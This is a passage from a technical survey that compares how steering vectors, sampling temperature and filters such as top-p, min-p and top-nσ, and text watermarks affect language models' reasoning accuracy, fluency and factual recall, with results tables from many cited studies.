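The largest losses on GSM8K came where many replies were already failing to end properly. The average loss was 8 points where fewer than 5% of replies failed this way at the nearest tested strengths, and 53 points where at least 30% did. Llama 3.1 8B is a partial exception, because its 8-bit version still lost an average of 23 points after the researchers excluded strengths with failure rates above 10%. However, that result varied so much between runs that it may not reflect a stable effect.

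### Perplexity and benchmark scores as strength rises

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted perplexity and benchmark scores against steering strength in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. On Gemma 2-2B, they tested four ways of building a steering vector, with targets such as anger and conspiracy theories rather than safety. Perplexity began to rise sharply at a strength of about 40. Scores on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro stayed close to normal up to about 50 and fell steeply between 50 and 150. Above 150, the scores approached zero and the text was incoherent.

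Reasoning does not fail first on these curves. If anything, perplexity starts to worsen slightly earlier, though the difference is too small to mean much with only five questions from each MMLU subject. The MMLU scores near zero suggest that the model had stopped giving usable answers, since a model that had lost its knowledge but could still name an option would score about 25% by chance.

Soo and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well the steered model predicts existing web pages, whereas most watermark studies use it to measure how predictable the model's own writing is. A model could get worse at predicting other people's text and still write well.

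Valentino and colleagues used the same kind of measure on vectors meant to stop models from judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They set the steering strength that worked best for each model on that task, then measured perplexity on web text and accuracy on two logic tests not used to build the vectors.

| Model | Perplexity, English | ProntoQA | Rulebreakers |
|---|---|---|---|
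| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.3 → 24.8 | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.0 → 20.6 | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.6 → 15.2 | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

Gemma lost 16% of its accuracy on ProntoQA, a test of deduction over several premises, while its perplexity rose by 9%. ProntoQA questions are true-or-false, so the steered model was close to guessing. This is one of the few results that directly concern multi-step reasoning, and it fits the suspected pattern of reasoning declining before fluency. The other two models' ProntoQA scores improved while their perplexity rose slightly, which doesn't fit the pattern. Gemma also had the largest rise in perplexity, which suggests that the vector disturbed it more in general.

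When several steering vectors act at once, correcting for the overlap between them can have little effect on fluency. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) applied this correction while steering models towards values such as accuracy or social justice. It raised median perplexity by 0.19 and left judged fluency almost unchanged. These figures compare corrected with uncorrected steering, so they don't measure how much steering itself affects fluency.

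### The range in which reasoning might fail first

The best evidence for such a range comes from large models at moderate strengths. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B and 70B towards or away from ten traits, including honesty and power-seeking. On questions like those used to build the vectors, steering became more effective up to a strength of about 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model. At strengths above 10, the models produced gibberish.

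Steering lowered the 70B model's MMLU score more than the 8B model's, although Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage better. They base this on coherence ratings, which fell much faster for the 8B model as strength increased. At a strength of 2, well within the 70B model's working range, vectors built from 89 examples cut its MMLU score by 8.4%, while the 8B model gained 3.7%. The quality of the vector mattered even more. With a vector built from a single example, the 70B model lost 60% and the 8B model lost 31%.

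Together with the honesty results for Llama-3.3-70B, this suggests that steering can lower knowledge scores while the text stays readable. But both results come from MMLU, which tests knowledge more than multi-step reasoning. GSM8K does test multi-step reasoning, and scores on it fall at steering strengths where most replies still end normally, but those results don't include ratings of the prose.

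At intermediate strengths, safety steering vectors reduce some models' accuracy before their text visibly breaks down, though this doesn't start at a fixed strength. At low strengths, the losses in reasoning and fluency are usually both small, and at strengths that produce runaway or incoherent text, both are severe. Accuracy didn't fall first with mirror steering in Llama-3.3-70B or target steering in Qwen3.6-27B at the working strength, where coherence fell proportionally at least as much as MMLU accuracy.

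## What do temperature and sampling filters do to answers and to prose?

High temperatures usually ruin both prose and answers, because the model drifts into gibberish before it reaches an answer. Sampling filters can prevent much of this damage, but they make little difference at the temperatures most systems use. Very low temperatures can make a model get stuck repeating itself, which is a serious problem for some reasoning models.

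### Four filters and one distribution

The filters differ in which tokens they keep:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token v whose probability is at least a fixed fraction b of the top token's: p(v) ≥ b · p_max.
- Top-nσ keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest one: z(v) ≥ z_max − nσ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary.

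Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because they found that models' probabilities for unlikely tokens are unreliable. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such filters work, with a proof that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution the model approximates. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat*, and Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced top-nσ in *Top-nσ*.

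The table compares the filters on the earlier sentence about the train's arrival, where "7", "8", "seven" and "noon" have logits of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Instead of "purple", the vocabulary now contains 10,000 nonsense tokens, half with a logit of −8 and half with −11, so the standard deviation of all the logits is about 1.5. The software applies the temperature first and the filter second.

| Filter | Tokens kept, T = 1 | Tokens kept, T = 2 | Chance of nonsense, T = 1 | Chance of nonsense, T = 2 |
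|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,004 | 10,004 | 2.0% | 87.3% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.02% | 4.9% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 3 | 6,866 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Each nonsense token is very unlikely, but there are thousands of them, and at temperature 2 they hold most of the probability. Top-p therefore includes some of them to reach 90%. Min-p compares each token's probability with the top token's, so it lets in only "noon". Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by T scales the gaps between them and their standard deviation equally.

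A filter that removes nonsense tokens can still leave a wrong answer among the tokens that can be sampled. Under top-nσ, the chance of sampling the wrong time, "8", rises from 27% at temperature 1 to 38% at temperature 2. A high temperature could therefore lower accuracy while the prose stays readable, if plausible wrong tokens often pass the filter.

### Why the order matters

Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for running models, apply the temperature before filtering by default. Another, llama.cpp, filters first. In the example, filtering first would make top-p keep the same three tokens at any temperature, and the temperature would only change the odds among them.

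*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined one decoding step in a science-fiction story by Llama 3.1 8B, with temperature applied before each filter. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p kept from 4 to 51,845. The number rose from 4 to 8 for min-p and stayed at 3 for top-nσ.

La Rosa measured how the order of temperature and top-p affects accuracy. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed the scores of seven models by at most 4 points. At 1.3, however, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.0% on MMLU-Pro when top-p came after temperature and 37.5% when it came before. The same settings could therefore give very different results in programs that apply the two steps in different orders.

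### Thirteen models at three temperatures

La Rosa mainly asked whether filters improve accuracy at the temperatures people use, since vendors' defaults mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0. The thirteen open-weight models, which had 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, answered questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. La Rosa kept the questions, prompts, length limits and scoring software the same throughout, and collected 232,700 graded outputs.

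The table shows MMLU-Pro results without a sampling filter for the six fragile models and two of the seven robust ones. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, the fragile models lost 17 to 38 points and the robust ones lost at most 10.

| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Hit length limit, T = 0.7 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 86% |
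| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% | 12% |

In the six fragile models, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that finished with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. One of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs started with "To solve this problem, we'll use the gross profit method" and ended in strings such as "sediment conduit France called coaching".

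La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 outputs without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. Of the sampled Llama 3.1 8B outputs that hit the length limit, all eight at temperature 1.3 had degenerated, while all eight at 0.7 were coherent reasoning cut short. This model lost accuracy because its prose collapsed. The audit didn't include the other five fragile models, so their length-limit counts are only indirect evidence of gibberish.

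Far fewer outputs finish at high temperatures, so counting finished wrong answers can also hide some damage. La Rosa compared the answers that finished at temperature 1.3 with greedy answers to the same questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79% with both methods, but Hermes 3 scored 48% against 64% for greedy decoding, and Mistral 7B, one of the robust models, scored 25% against 46%. At 0.7, these gaps were only 4 to 5 points. A high temperature therefore also makes completed answers worse in some models, perhaps by changing a few critical tokens.

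Size alone doesn't explain which models lose the most points. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B started from the same base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38. Solution length matters too. On GSM8K, where solutions are about half as long, only Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B lost more than 12 points.

Each task used only 50 questions, and the 50 from MMLU-Pro were all about business. A second set from all 14 subjects gave similar results on three models. La Rosa also turned off the models' hidden reasoning. In a small check with reasoning turned on, Qwen3 8B dropped from 56% to 46% on 25 MMLU-Pro questions, so the robust models may be less robust when they reason at length.

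### What the filters recover

Filters improved accuracy where the temperature had already lowered it. The table compares the MMLU-Pro accuracy of a fragile model and a robust one, averaged over versions compressed to different degrees. The software applied the temperature before the filters.

| Filter | Llama 3.1 8B, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Qwen3 8B, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
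| None | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% | 60.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% | 60.5% | 61.3% | 60.5% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% | 60.2% | 61.3% | 57.0% |
| Min-p, b = 0.05 | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% | 61.0% | 59.2% | 59.7% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 58.7% |

La Rosa tried filters on four of the fragile models, and every filter raised accuracy at temperature 1.3. The best filter for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at temperature 0.7. This result slightly overstates the filters' benefit, because La Rosa picked the best one after seeing the results.

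On six robust models, no filter reliably beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. The largest observed gain was 3.3 points, although the statistics are consistent with a true gain of up to 9 points.

Even robust models collapse at a high enough temperature. Gemma 3 12B scored 84 points lower on GSM8K at 2.0 than at 0.7. Top-nσ prevented a collapse in all three models that La Rosa tested at temperatures up to 2.0.

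### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that their min-p filter improves both the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their main GSM8K results come from Mistral 7B.

| Filter | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% | 0% |

Min-p clearly does best at temperature 1.5, but it still loses almost half of the accuracy it had at 0.7. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, min-p scored 24.6% at temperature 3 and top-p scored 0.5%, but guessing among the four options gives 25%. Min-p may therefore have kept the model answering without preserving much reasoning.

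Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence for min-p and concluded that it doesn't show an advantage. One objection is that filters tested with more settings have more chances to get a high score by luck. They ran a range of small models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with up to six settings per filter, then compared each filter's best score over an equal number of tries. Min-p did no better than the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the others for 2 of 12 models.

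Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the human ratings. The original analysis left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, and pooled the results from all settings. They instead ran twelve separate tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five. With twelve tests, some will probably look significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, min-p was significantly better only on quality compared with plain sampling at temperature 3.

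The order in which the software applied the filter and the temperature may have affected these ratings. In the original human study, it filtered first, which protects top-p as well as min-p. That may be why readers still gave top-p's stories 7.1 out of 10 for quality at temperature 3, against 7.6 for min-p's. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a new study with the temperature applied first. Min-p beat the other methods in some conditions, but scores in those conditions were lower overall than in the best conditions at lower temperatures.

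On a creative writing test, the paper reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0% instead of 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1% instead of 50.4%). The opposite choices would have put top-p slightly ahead.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues' GSM8K test compares each filter at its best temperature, which hides any benefit that appears only at high temperatures. They accept that there is weak evidence of such a benefit, but note that performance is worse at high temperatures than at normal ones. La Rosa's results support both points, as min-p recovered much of the accuracy that fragile models lost at temperature 1.3 but did not improve the accuracy of robust models at 0.7 and 1.0.

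### Longer outputs and larger models

Roush and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original min-p paper, found that most filters perform about the same at temperature 1. They tested 29 models with up to 122 billion parameters, including models that reason before they answer.

Filters also matter for a fairly large reasoning model, though at a temperature few people would choose. With its reasoning turned on, Qwen3.8 27B solved 61% to 64% of a set of programming problems under every filter at temperatures up to 1. At 1.3, it solved only 51% with top-p, but still solved 63% with min-p and top-nσ.

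The choice of filter mattered even more at temperature 2 for agents, which work through a task over many commands. At temperature 1, agents running on Qwen3.5 9B fixed 33 to 37 of 100 real software issues, whichever filter they used. At temperature 2, agents with top-p or top-k fixed none, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns, while agents with top-nσ fixed 51.

Prose quality fell in the same way. The researchers had ten models write 16,000-token stories, and a judge model rated the quality of each passage. At temperature 1, the opening passages scored about 5 out of 10 under every filter. At temperature 2, they scored 1 to 2 with top-p or top-k and 5.1 with top-nσ. In half of all steps, top-nσ kept only one token, so temperature had no effect on the choice.

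Results on short replies may not carry over to long ones. *Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a filter that limits how spread out the remaining probabilities can be. When the temperature rose from 1 to 2, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 34% with top-p but by only 4% with Top-H. But in Roush and colleagues' tests, agents using Top-H at temperature 2 fixed no software issues.

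### When accuracy and prose come apart

In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested word problems and creative writing at very high temperatures. For the creative writing, a judge model compared each text with one written by greedy decoding, so 50% means the two were equally good.

| Model and filter | GSM8K, T = 1 | GSM8K, T = 3 | Writing wins, T = 1 | Writing wins, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
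| Llama 3 8B, top-p | 76.3% | 2.5% | 49.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, min-p | 75.4% | 28.8% | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, top-nσ | 75.4% | 72.6% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, top-p | 92.8% | 91.7% | 54.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, min-p | 93.2% | 91.7% | 49.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, top-nσ | 93.4% | 92.9% | 54.8% | 50.8% |

Llama 3 8B with min-p fits the suspected pattern, since it lost most of its accuracy while its writing held up. Qwen3 4B with top-p shows the reverse, as its writing became almost worthless but it still solved 92% of the word problems. One likely reason is that Qwen is nearly certain of most tokens in an easy word problem, so it rarely samples an unlikely one even at temperature 3. A story has many plausible next words at each step, and the flatter distribution lets more unlikely tokens through.

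The Llama result is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the solutions and the stories are different texts. When the researchers had a judge look for incoherent passages in 128 solutions to word problems, nearly all of min-p's text counted as noise at temperatures of 2 and above. That would mean the solutions had lost their fluency too, but it is hard to reconcile with the 63% accuracy that Llama 3 8B reached with min-p at temperature 2. Neither measurement establishes whether the solutions stayed fluent.

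With top-nσ, accuracy and writing quality both stayed close to their original levels. The problem in the train example, where temperature favours a plausible wrong answer over the right one, seems to have been rare in these tests.

### Loops at low temperature

Low temperatures can make prose worse without making answers much less accurate. Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that decoding methods that search for the most probable text produce bland, incoherent or repetitive prose. But greedy decoding does little harm on short problems. In the seven main models La Rosa tested, accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding was within about 2 points of accuracy at temperature 0.7.

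Greedy decoding seems to damage prose less in models trained to follow instructions. In Ding and colleagues' writing test, texts sampled with top-p at temperature 1 beat greedy ones only 50% to 55% of the time.

However, loops have reappeared in reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight reasoning models on AIME competition problems. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76% of responses looped in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and 37% in a 32-billion-parameter version. Loops were also more common on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones.

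Reasoning and fluency break down together when a model gets stuck repeating itself. On a problem that asked for the probability that the last of six two-letter words, in alphabetical order, contains the letter G, OpenThinker3 began sensibly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair of letters and never moved on.

Pipis and colleagues suggest that models loop when the next useful step is hard to learn but a repetitive step is easy. Suppose the training examples take the useful step 70% of the time and go back over old ground 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% among them and gives each 14%. In general, for a repetitive step with probability p and n steps that the model can't tell apart,

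P(repetitive step) = p, P(each possible useful step) = (1 − p)/n

Greedy decoding then picks the repetitive step every time, although the training examples usually moved forward. Small models trained on a path-finding task with these proportions looped at low temperatures.

Raising the temperature from zero can therefore improve accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in nine small reasoning models and found that higher temperatures tended to raise peak accuracy on mathematics but make results less stable. Accuracy differed by up to 15 points between temperatures and by up to 8 between top-p settings, and higher top-p values generally did better. Part of this spread is probably due to chance, because some tests had only 30 or 40 problems.

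Stronger models may be less sensitive to temperature. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested Grok 4.1 on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. With extended reasoning, it solved between 54% and 56% at every temperature from 0 to 1. The reported benefit of reasoning grew from a factor of 6 at temperature 0 to a factor of 14 at temperature 1, almost entirely because the results without reasoning fell from 7 correct answers out of 78 to 3.

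Raising the temperature stops most loops but doesn't correct the learning errors that, according to Pipis and colleagues, cause them. Even at temperatures where OpenThinker3 rarely looped, its responses were much longer than those of QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training examples.

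## Is factual recall as fragile as multi-step reasoning?

Factual recall can be as fragile as multi-step reasoning, and in several experiments its scores fell more. But which falls more depends on the intervention and the test, and sometimes on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score.

### Remembering a fact and copying one

A model can recall a fact from its training, which researchers call closed-book recall, or copy it from text in the prompt. Many commercial systems do the second, using software to find relevant documents and add them to the prompt.

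Factual recall may be less fragile than multi-step reasoning because fewer tokens have to be right. A year may take one or two tokens, while a calculation contains many that matter. Suppose an intervention independently changes each decisive token to a wrong one with a probability of 1%, and the model never recovers. An answer with one decisive token then fails 1% of the time, and an answer with twenty fails about 18% of the time. However, a model that writes out a calculation may correct a mistake in a later step, whereas a wrong date usually goes uncorrected. A fact near the end of a long answer also depends on all the altered text before it.

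### Watermarks when the answer is in the prompt

Ye and colleagues tested copying by writing 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 250 for each of four types of fact: numbers, dates, identifiers (such as names and codes) and descriptions. Three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions with and without a watermark, using the same passages, settings and random seeds. An answer counted as wrong if it changed a fact, contradicted the passage or left out something the question asked for.

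Some answers improve by chance under a watermark, so the researchers measured the net loss:

Δ = (right answers that became wrong − wrong answers that became right) / all answers

The comparison covers six watermarks at equal detectability, meaning that a detector caught the same share of watermarked texts for each at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table gives net losses for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. SWEET is a green-list watermark that skips tokens the model predicts with high confidence, and GumbelSoft is a variant of Gumbel-max with more varied output.

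| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DipMark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Losses in the other two models were within 2 points of these, and the largest model was no more resistant than the others. SWEET did surprisingly poorly. It spares only the tokens a model is sure of, and Ye and colleagues found that the model was often unsure of factual tokens, so SWEET left many of them unprotected.

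The losses under distribution-preserving watermarks may come from the particular keys, or from keyed numbers that recurred within a text. TextSeal turned 7.7% of factual answers from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right. It had almost no effect on arithmetic in Sander and colleagues' tests, but those tests used different models, so the comparison doesn't show that TextSeal harms recall more than reasoning.

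Both the watermarked and unwatermarked runs used a mild repetition penalty and a ban on repeated three-token sequences. If these rules covered the passage as well as the answer, they would have discouraged exact copying and perhaps made the models more vulnerable to a watermark.

With the green-list watermark, losses were larger for numbers and dates than for the other two types of fact. A description can be reworded and stay correct, but changing a digit usually makes a number wrong. One passage gave a patient's fasting glucose as 145–162, the peak as 210 and the overnight low as 78. The watermarked answer gave 145–160, 200–210 and 73.

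Some wrong answers are fluent. Under the SynthID-style watermark, a model cited the case "Doe v. Smithson" instead of "Doe v. Smith", the name in the passage. The wrong answer had a perplexity of 3.31, lower than the correct answer's 4.17. Errors of this kind occurred in 1.7% of cases.

On average, though, fluency also declined. With the green-list watermark, perplexity rose from 1.45 to 3.01 at 50% detection, while accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. At 90% detection, perplexity reached 12.98. One answer at a strong setting gave the patient's "glucrose range" in "milligrm/dltrange". The experiment therefore shows that watermarks can cause factual errors in fluent text, but not that factual accuracy generally declines before fluency does.

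### How earlier words affect a later fact

Ye and colleagues split the change in a token's score into two parts:

total change = watermark's change to this token + effect of the altered text before it

Both parts contributed to the change from "May 12" to "May 21" in the earlier example. The altered text can draw the model's attention away from the evidence. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current step.

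To isolate the second part, the researchers switched the watermark off whenever the next token belonged to a fact. They added up the attention weights on the tokens in the passage that supported the fact. For all six watermarks, this total fell as the watermark in the text already written became more detectable. The factual tokens carried no watermark, so the drop must have come from the watermarked tokens before them.

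In another experiment, the model answered three questions about one passage, with the same target question placed first, second or third. The evidence, the settings and the watermark's detectability stayed the same. With a watermark, the model attended less to the evidence when the question came later, but position had much less effect without one.

Errors followed a similar pattern. The loss caused directly at the factual tokens stayed fairly constant through the answer, while the loss that remained after protecting those tokens grew and became the larger of the two after about 70 tokens. A fact copied late in a long answer is therefore exposed to some of the same effects of earlier interventions as the last line of a calculation.

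### Repairing the facts without losing the watermark

The researchers designed a repair for each part. In the first, software lists the names, dates, numbers and other facts in the passage and leaves those tokens' scores unchanged. The second raises the model's attention to the evidence by an amount fitted on separate examples. Protecting tokens weakens the watermark, so they adjusted its strength until the detector caught the same share of texts as before.

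Two general methods for reducing factual errors, DoLa and DeCoRe, served as comparisons for these repairs. DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers of the network, and DeCoRe targets the parts of the network that retrieve information from the prompt. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B with a green-list watermark at 90% detection.

| Method | Net factual loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | 12.9 points | 12.98 |
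| DoLa | 9.6 points | 2.84 |
| DeCoRe | 3.2 points | 6.74 |
| Protect factual tokens | 2.4 points | 6.20 |
| Protect tokens and restore attention | 0.9 points | 5.35 |

DoLa brought perplexity most of the way back to normal but recovered only a quarter of the lost accuracy. This is better evidence than any single fluent error that fluency and accuracy can diverge, because both measures are averages over the same set of questions.

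Across the six watermarks, the two repairs together removed 85% to 94% of Llama's loss at 90% detection. At 98% detection they removed only 56% to 76%, leaving losses of 2 to 6 points. They also couldn't fix an answer that had already gone badly wrong. For the garbled glucose report, the repaired answer gave the right fasting range but left out the peak and the overnight low.

The repairs have other limits. Software can list the facts in a supplied passage, but not those a model recalls from memory. The published formula removes the bias only from tokens on the list, so if "12" is in the passage and "21" is not, "21" can still get a bonus that "12" does not. The large measured gains suggest that this was uncommon. The success of the attention repair only partly supports the proposed cause, since extra attention to the evidence might also help a model with no watermark.

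### Recall and arithmetic under the same watermark

Ye and colleagues didn't test reasoning, but some other watermark studies tested both reasoning and factual recall. An early one, *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023), used Meta's original LLaMA models. The table shows accuracy without and with a green-list watermark whose lists depend on the previous token. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual recall, and the models answered these questions without a supplied document.

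| Test | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.7% → 19.5% | 28.2% → 25.1% | 33.5% → 31.6% |
| TriviaQA | 56.9% → 55.3% | 63.6% → 62.2% | 70.0% → 69.0% |
| GSM8K | 10.3% → 11.1% | 17.2% → 17.3% | 35.1% → 35.6% |

When the green lists depended only on the previous token, factual recall fell in every case, while arithmetic never did. The smallest model's GSM8K score had little room to fall because it was already failing nine out of ten problems, but the 30B model solved about as many arithmetic problems as Natural Questions items. When the green lists depended on the previous four tokens, the 30B model's GSM8K score fell by 1.0 point and its Natural Questions score by 1.9. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

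The watermark also affected the two recall tests differently, lowering the models' scores by 6% to 11% of their original value on Natural Questions but by only 1% to 3% on TriviaQA. Gumbel-max changed scores by no more than 0.2 points on any of the three tests.

*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan et al., 2026) tested watermarks on diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds, not necessarily from left to right. The paper evaluated LLaDA 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on GSM8K.

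| Watermark | MMLU | Change | GSM8K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – |
| DLM-KGW | 52.6% | −11.3 | 53.2% | −4.4 |
| PatternMark | 55.6% | −8.3 | 51.4% | −6.2 |
| UMR | 56.9% | −7.1 | 52.7% | −4.9 |
| DGMark | 57.9% | −6.0 | 52.3% | −5.3 |
| DenMark | 63.6% | −0.3 | 51.8% | −5.8 |

Four of the watermarks lowered MMLU scores more than GSM8K scores, although the gap under DGMark was small. DenMark, the paper's own method, lowered GSM8K scores more. DLM-KGW adapts the green list to diffusion models and favours particular tokens, which can directly change a multiple-choice answer. DenMark instead samples several possible updates to a stretch of text and keeps the one whose meaning best matches a secret key. At the low temperature used for these tests, nearly all the samples for a short answer probably agree, so DenMark has few distinct options to choose from. Samples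 for a worked solution can differ more.

A watermark's effect on writing quality didn't predict its effect on knowledge. On three sets of writing prompts, a judge model's average score for LLaDA 1.5 fell from 7.8 to 7.5 with the DLM-KGW watermark and to 7.4 with DenMark. Although DenMark lowered the writing score slightly more, it barely lowered the MMLU score. However, MMLU is an imperfect measure of recall because some of its questions require calculation or logic.

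### Steering can spare facts or suppress them

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured MMLU and TriviaQA scores while steering six models. They used three vectors, including one for self-awareness and one for a preference for short-term reward, and applied each in both directions. The table gives the largest change in score for each model, in percentage points.

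| Model | MMLU, unsteered | Largest change | TriviaQA, unsteered | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | +0.5 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | +12.3 | 18.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | −3.2 | 62.8% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | −1.5 | 64.2% | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | −8.5 | 47.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 0 | 33.7% | −1.1 |

Accuracy seems to hold up better on TriviaQA than on MMLU under steering, but much of the table is hard to interpret. The largest change, a 12-point gain from a self-awareness vector, more likely reflects the form of the answers than the model's knowledge. Gemma scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so its score there couldn't fall much further. The TriviaQA scores of all four Qwen models stayed the same to a tenth of a point in all six steered conditions, so steering may not have changed their answers at all. Only Llama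 lost accuracy on both tests, and it lost more on MMLU.

Steering can also harm facts more than logic, especially when suppressing content is the aim. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wanted models to judge an argument by its form, whether or not its conclusion is believable. They trained small networks to take the activations for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" and predict the activations for its abstract version, "All X need Y". During generation, the software blends the two:

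h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ

Here h is the model's own activation, ĥ is the prediction and α sets the strength. When six steered models were tested on a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy fell more in factual subjects, such as geography, biology and world history, than in formal logic and abstract algebra.

This is the expected result of a method that removes the difference between flowers and X. The choice of subjects may also have contributed, because formal logic and abstract algebra are hard for models of this size, so scores have less room to fall. At the strengths that worked best for judging arguments, about 0.4 to 0.6, perplexity on web text rose by 5% or less, though this doesn't measure the fluency of the models' own writing.

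### Randomness and facts

Random sampling poses a simpler risk. After "Barack Obama was born in", several years are plausible and only one is right. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, where the words so far leave fewer true ways to finish it. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, makes top-p stricter with each token:

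pₜ = max(ω, p · λ^(t−1))

Here, t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is its lowest value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 at the start of the next sentence.

The researchers had a model with 1.3 billion parameters continue true statements. They measured the share of names and other specific entities in the continuations that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. They also measured variety as the number of distinct four-word sequences relative to length.

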